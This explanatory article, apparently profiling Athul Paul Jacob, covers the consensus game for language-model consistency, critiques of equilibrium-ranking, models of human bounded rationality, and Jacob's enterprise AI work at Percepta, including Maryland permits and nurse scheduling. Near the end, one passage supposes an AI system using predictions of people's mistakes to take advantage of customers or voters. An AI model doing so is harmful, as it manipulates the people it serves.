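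Gains were also small when the model wrote its own answers. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the procedure sampled ten answers and ranked them. The score was the share of chosen answers whose wording was closer to correct reference answers than to incorrect ones. LLaMA-7B went from 33.4% with ordinary decoding to 34.3% or 34.6%, depending on which role ranked the answers. LLaMA-13B improved more, from 33.1% to as much as 39.8%, but the adjusted discriminator alone got 39.1%, and that difference is well within the variation between runs.

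For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model wrote 20 solutions to each problem. Choosing the most common answer gave 14.7% accuracy for LLaMA-7B and 22.5% for LLaMA-13B, while weighting the solutions by equilibrium-ranking gave 15.1% and 23.0% at best. Gordon (2024) explains in *Using ideas from game theory to improve the reliability of language models*, an MIT article about the project, that the system had trouble producing wrong answers to math problems. That would weaken the game, which needs a contrast between the generator's two tasks.

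The paper won one of two best paper awards at R0-FoMo, a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on the robustness of large pretrained models. ICLR 2024 then accepted it as a spotlight paper, according to Gordon and Andreas's CV. The original piKL paper was also a spotlight at ICML 2022, according to *Papers*, the publication list of Andreas's group at MIT CSAIL.

### Why agreement isn't truth

The consensus game has no outside source of facts. It uses only two sets of probabilities from one model, which learned both from the same text. If that text repeats a misconception often enough, the model may both write the false answer and judge it correct. The game would then still rank the false answer first and raise the probability each role assigns to it.

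It can even make things worse when one role is right. If the discriminator in the Obama example had only slightly favored Honolulu and the generator had strongly favored Chicago, both roles would have ended up giving Chicago a probability of about 99%. The final percentages are therefore a poor guide to how likely an answer is to be true. How well the method works depends on how often the more confident role is also the more accurate one, and the results above suggest that for these models it often was.

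In *Truth or Deceit?*, Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024) raise this problem and several others. They call an answer "specious" if both roles accept it and it seems correct but is wrong. They also point out that the game has more than one equilibrium, and that equilibrium-ranking is not guaranteed to converge and can take a long time to settle. In one of their examples, it needed about 3,000 rounds and kept fluctuating along the way.

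Jacob and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this. The theory behind piKL covers the average of play over all rounds, and they offered no formal proof that the final policies converge, though they reported that the policies converged in practice. Slowness also seems a minor problem for multiple-choice questions, since 3,000 rounds would take about an eighth of a second.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, the Bayesian Decoding Game, has each role respond to the other's latest policy instead of the average of all past ones. In their example, the roles agreed within about 100 rounds. Across four multiple-choice tests and both LLaMA models, the game averaged 60.1%, compared with 59.0% for equilibrium-ranking. With LLaMA-13B, it did worse on RACE-High (60.3% against 62.8%) and slightly worse on GSM8K (22.7% against 23.0%).

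A second stage is meant to catch specious answers. It combines the correctness score with a separate clarity score, gradually gives clarity more weight, and flags the answers whose ranking changes. The flags may help a human reader decide which answers to check more carefully. But a clear answer can still be false, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach addresses errors caused by inconsistency, not by poor reasoning.

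Both papers' main experiments used LLaMA models from 2023, which were weak by current standards, so the results can't show how often a current model's two roles would disagree or how much reconciling them would help. Equilibrium-ranking helped least on GSM8K, which may be the best guide because the models wrote out their reasoning there before answering, as many current models do by default.

### Modeling how people speak and plan

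The other paper in the last part of the thesis, *Regularized Conventions* (2024), uses nearly the same mathematics to describe how people interpret each other's words. Someone who hears "I ate some of the cookies" will usually infer that some are left, although the sentence would be true even if none were. In the paper, published at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, Jacob, Farina and Andreas model such inferences as an equilibrium. The speaker and listener gain by understanding each other and are penalized for departing from the default meanings of words.

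According to the thesis, this model did better on several datasets than two established kinds of model. In the first, each person makes the best response to the other. In the second, called rational speech act models, speakers and listeners reason about each other in turn, starting from the literal meaning.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, which Jacob wrote with Abhishek Gupta and Andreas for ICLR 2024, is about the mistakes people make. Researchers commonly model these as random noise added to good decisions. This paper instead assumes that people plan sensibly but stop after a limited number of steps, and it estimates that limit from their actions. The method predicted behavior as well as or better than noise models in navigation, communication and chess. The estimated limits were also meaningful, since stronger chess players tended to have higher ones.

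Jacob returned to chess in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (ICLR 2025), a project led by Yiming Zhang that came out after the thesis. It presents Allie, a model that learned from records of online games to predict which moves people make, how long they think and when they resign. Allie searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. Unlike the piKL chess agents, Allie played people online. Against opponents rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from theirs by an average of only 49 Elo points.

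## What does Jacob work on now, and what has Jacob said in public about AI?

Jacob is co-founder and Chief AI Officer of Percepta, a company that builds AI systems for hospitals, financial firms, manufacturers and governments. General Catalyst, which wholly owns Percepta, announced the company in October 2025. Jacob's public statements about AI come mostly from interviews in early 2024, near the end of Jacob's doctorate. They mainly discuss making language models more consistent and AI that helps people who make mistakes.

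### What Percepta does

Before Percepta, Jacob was an AI Fellow at General Catalyst. According to the General Catalyst profile, Jacob worked on agents and strategic decision-making at Google, as well as at Meta and Microsoft. Jacob still works with General Catalyst's teams on investments and on AI-centered plans to start or buy companies.

In General Catalyst's *Unveiling Percepta* (2025), the firm's CEO, Hemant Taneja, and Percepta's CEO, Hirsh Jain, argue that most large organizations struggle to get beyond AI pilots and prototypes. To address this, Percepta places engineers, researchers and product managers inside the client's organization, where they redesign the work along with the software. Jain previously spent seven years at Palantir, a data company known for a similar practice. In General Catalyst's profile *Hirsh Jain*, he contrasts Percepta's approach with ordinary consulting and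 with AI products that each solve a single problem.

Two Percepta engineers, Raj Mehta and Anushka Gupta, described the work at an event held by Pursuit, a nonprofit that trains people for technology jobs. Nahar (2026) reports in *Bringing AI to Enterprise* that Mehta said a client sometimes needs only help setting up Claude or ChatGPT. In other cases the team builds custom software or trains an open-source model, for example when the client's data has to stay private. Mehta also said that AI "isn't always the right solution". Percepta now has large competitors in OpenAI and Anthropic, which have launched similar services, though Anthropic is also a Percepta partner.

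Percepta reports good results, but outsiders can't easily check them. On its homepage, *Harness the Frontier*, the company claims annual savings of $17 million for an unnamed Fortune 500 financial services client. In the launch announcement, Taneja and Jain credit the company with better fraud detection at banks and less overstocking at manufacturers, but they give no figures.

### Permits in Maryland

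The best-documented deployment is in Maryland. In November 2025 the state's governor, Wes Moore, announced a partnership with Percepta and Anthropic to improve public services. The Rockefeller Foundation helped fund it, according to Axios' *Maryland taps AI for housing and government benefits* (2025).

Anthropic's part is mainly about benefits. A Claude-based assistant is meant to help residents apply for food aid, Medicaid and other programs, and to point out programs they may have missed. Anthropic reports that Maryland manually processes more than 150,000 documents a month for its assistance programs. Caseworkers will use Claude to check these documents and people's eligibility.

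Percepta's work with Maryland mainly involves permits and licenses. The state has more than 1,300 of them, according to Route Fifty's *Maryland partners with tech companies to build an AI-ready workforce* (2025). Nishant Shah, Maryland's senior adviser for responsible AI, told Route Fifty that Percepta can help state employees work out where AI would be useful and turn their experiments into working systems.

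According to a press release from Governor Wes Moore's office, *Maryland Governor Wes Moore Announces Landmark AI Partnership to Transform State Service*, Percepta's engineers had already been working since July 2025 with the state's environment and information technology departments on a self-service portal for environmental site assessments. These assessments check whether land may be contaminated, which lenders often want to know before they finance a building. Moore's office expected the portal to speed up construction projects.

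It's less clear how much time Percepta has saved. The company claims on its homepage that it reduced the time needed for a "critical state permitting process", but doesn't name the state. In *Maryland Department of Environment Launches Online Environmental Service Center With Electronic Payment* (2026), Maryland's environment department reports that its permit turnaround times improved by 25% in 2025. For minor projects in tidal wetlands, the time fell from 90 days to 46. But the department credits the new online center to its partnership with the state's own digital service, and doesn't mention Percepta or AI in the announcement. Some of the time it expects to save comes from online payment, because mailing a check used to add about two weeks. The 25% improvement therefore can't be attributed to Percepta.

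### The research lab and the two essays

Jacob leads Percepta's research lab with Costis Daskalakis, a member of Jacob's thesis committee. Daskalakis is also a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, as HLTH's *General Catalyst Launches Percepta to Drive AI Transformation Across Enterprises* (2025) reports. The launch announcement describes the lab's research as a blend of four things:

- foundation models, which are large models with broad training, such as the language models behind Claude
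- reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error
- optimization, the search for the best choice that satisfies a set of constraints
- game theory, for situations where the result also depends on what others choose

Jacob had worked with this kind of mixture before on Cicero, which combined a language model with reinforcement learning and a game-theoretic planner. Percepta's homepage describes the company's aim as "superhuman-level decision-making" across industries. Its list of research areas includes operations research in place of game theory.

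Jacob has written two essays for Percepta's blog. The first, *Beyond the Sandbox*, appeared in the company's *Field Notes* on March 11, 2026. In it, Jacob argues that real-world decisions demand more than benchmarks, and writes that Percepta is building systems that "learn and improve through deployment".

A sandbox is a closed environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside it. Diplomacy is a sandbox with complete rules and exact scores, where an agent can lose any number of practice games without hurting anyone. A hospital or a permit office has none of these advantages, so success in a game or on a benchmark may not carry over to those settings.

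The second essay, *Shaping the frontier of decision-making* (2026), followed on November 10. Jacob presents Percepta's "agentic operations research thesis" as a way to transform the world's most critical institutions. Operations research uses mathematical models to decide how to allocate limited resources, such as trucks, stock or staff. "Agentic" usually describes AI that carries out a task in several steps, using software tools. The phrase therefore suggests AI agents that help set up, solve and update such models.

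### An example: scheduling nurses

One of Mehta and Gupta's projects addressed a classic operations research problem, though they didn't use Jacob's term. A nurse manager at a large hospital system in the Midwest spent hours every week drawing up schedules by hand, and Percepta's team built a tool to draw them up.

A standard way to model this problem is to let x(n,s) equal 1 if nurse n works shift s, and 0 otherwise. The rule against working two shifts in a row then becomes

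x(n,s) + x(n,s+1) ≤ 1

for every nurse and every pair of consecutive shifts. Another rule adds up x(n,s) over all the nurses and requires the total for each shift to reach the number the unit needs. A third limits each nurse's weekly total. A program called a solver then looks for the schedule that obeys all the rules and does best on some score, such as the number of nurses' requests it grants. Ten nurses and 21 shifts give 2²¹⁰ possible schedules, or more than 10⁶³, so checking them one by one is out of the question. Solvers get around this by ruling out huge groups of schedules at once.

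Finding out what the rules are is often harder. Percepta's team spent several days in the nursing units, watching and asking questions. They learned that each nurse had limits that changed from week to week, and that some combinations of nurses, or of nurses and doctors, worked better than others. The manager had been tracking all this with a pencil. Mehta said there were many things the team hadn't known to consider.

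An agent could help at this stage. If a nurse wrote to say that she couldn't work nights in March, the agent could turn the message into a constraint, run the solver again and show the manager what had changed. (This is only an illustration. Nahar's account doesn't describe the hospital's tool in that much detail.)

The tool also failed at least once. One night it produced a schedule that gave a group of nurses no shifts for the entire month. The manager called, and the team found the problem and fixed it. Nahar doesn't give the cause, but this can happen without breaking any rule. Suppose a unit has three nurses, Ana, Ben and Cleo, and needs one of them for each of four consecutive shifts, with nobody working two in a row. If Ana takes the first and third shifts and Ben takes the second and fourth, every shift is covered and Cleo never works. That schedule is valid unless there is a rule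 that every nurse must get at least one shift.

This case gives some support to Jacob's argument about benchmarks, because no benchmark could have tested for rules that only the manager knew. It also shows the risk of learning through deployment, since a bad schedule can leave a nurse without a month's work if nobody catches it, whereas a bad move in self-play harms no one.

### Making language models more consistent

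Jacob's best-known public comments are about the consensus game, a method for making the answers a language model writes consistent with the answers it judges correct. "There is a disconnect when the same question is phrased differently," Jacob said in Quanta Magazine's *Game Theory Can Make AI More Correct and Efficient* (2024).

The idea came from the Cicero project, in which Meta's team had tried to build the best language model for playing a game. Jacob wondered whether they could instead build the best game for improving a language model. Both roles in the consensus game earn points when they agree, and Jacob compared these points to the treats people use to teach a dog a trick. The comparison is loose, because a dog remembers the trick, whereas the game doesn't change the language model and starts afresh with each question.

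Jacob's claims in these interviews are mostly about reliability and consistency, but the articles sometimes include stronger claims. Gordon writes that the two roles reach an answer that "accurately reflects reality", which the method can't guarantee. Jacob told Gordon that it was "a pleasant surprise" to beat a model ten times the size, and called the method a first step toward combining strategic decision-making with language generation.

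When Quanta's article came out in May 2024, Jacob was still developing his planned next step, the "ensemble game". A strong language model answers a question alongside at least two smaller ones, an ally and an adversary. It earns one point for matching the ally's answer and another for differing from the adversary's. If the ally's answer is Honolulu and the adversary's is Chicago, the strong model earns two points for Honolulu, none for Chicago and one for any other answer. But if the ally and the adversary agree, it earns one point whatever it answers, so the points can't guide its choice. Jacob reported preliminary results in which the game improved an already strong model without further training.

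Ian Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind were using game theory to help language models in strategic situations, such as negotiations, while Jacob's group was using it to improve language models at general tasks. Jacob called these "two branches of the same tree" and hoped to see them converge "in a year or two", which would mean by about May 2026.

Language models became more strategic in that time, but the general-purpose models that learned to play full-press Diplomacy did so without a specialized planner like Cicero's, so this was not the convergence Jacob had in mind. The lab at Percepta, which combines foundation models with game theory, is closer to it.

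### Helping people who make mistakes

In January 2024, while an intern at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, Jacob told MIT EECS that he was interested in understanding how people behave and using that understanding to build better AI systems. The game Diplomacy had raised the question of how to model people who don't always act rationally.

Three months later, MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior* (2024) described latent inference budgets, the method that estimates how far ahead a person plans. Jacob explained its practical purpose: if an AI agent can tell from someone's past behavior that they are about to make a mistake, it "could step in and offer a better way to do it", or it could adapt to the person's weaknesses.

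Suppose a chess player's past games suggest that they usually look two moves ahead. A helper could stay quiet about a threat one move away, which the player will probably see, and warn them about a trap four moves deep. A helper that modeled mistakes as random noise would have a harder time telling which warnings the player needed. Jacob was most struck by how easy the estimated budgets were to interpret. For example, planning was longer for harder problems, a pattern the team hadn't expected the algorithm to pick up naturally.

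Predictions of human mistakes can be used to exploit people as well as to help them. Diplodocus used its predictions of human blunders to win games, and an AI system could use similar predictions to take advantage of a customer or a voter. Jacob's comments in the MIT articles are about the helpful uses. He doesn't explain there how an agent should tell a mistake from a choice it wouldn't have made, which is harder outside chess because people's goals are less obvious.

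Jacob's more recent statements are about where people should use AI. Jacob and four other founders signed the letter in Percepta's *Build AI for real people, in the real world*. They write that many well-known technology companies mainly sell software to other software companies. The founders would rather work on long-standing problems in fields such as healthcare and government. They say they are confident but also call the work "equal parts terrifying and exhilarating". Neither the letter nor Jacob's comments in the 2024 interviews address catastrophic risks from AI or how governments should regulate it.
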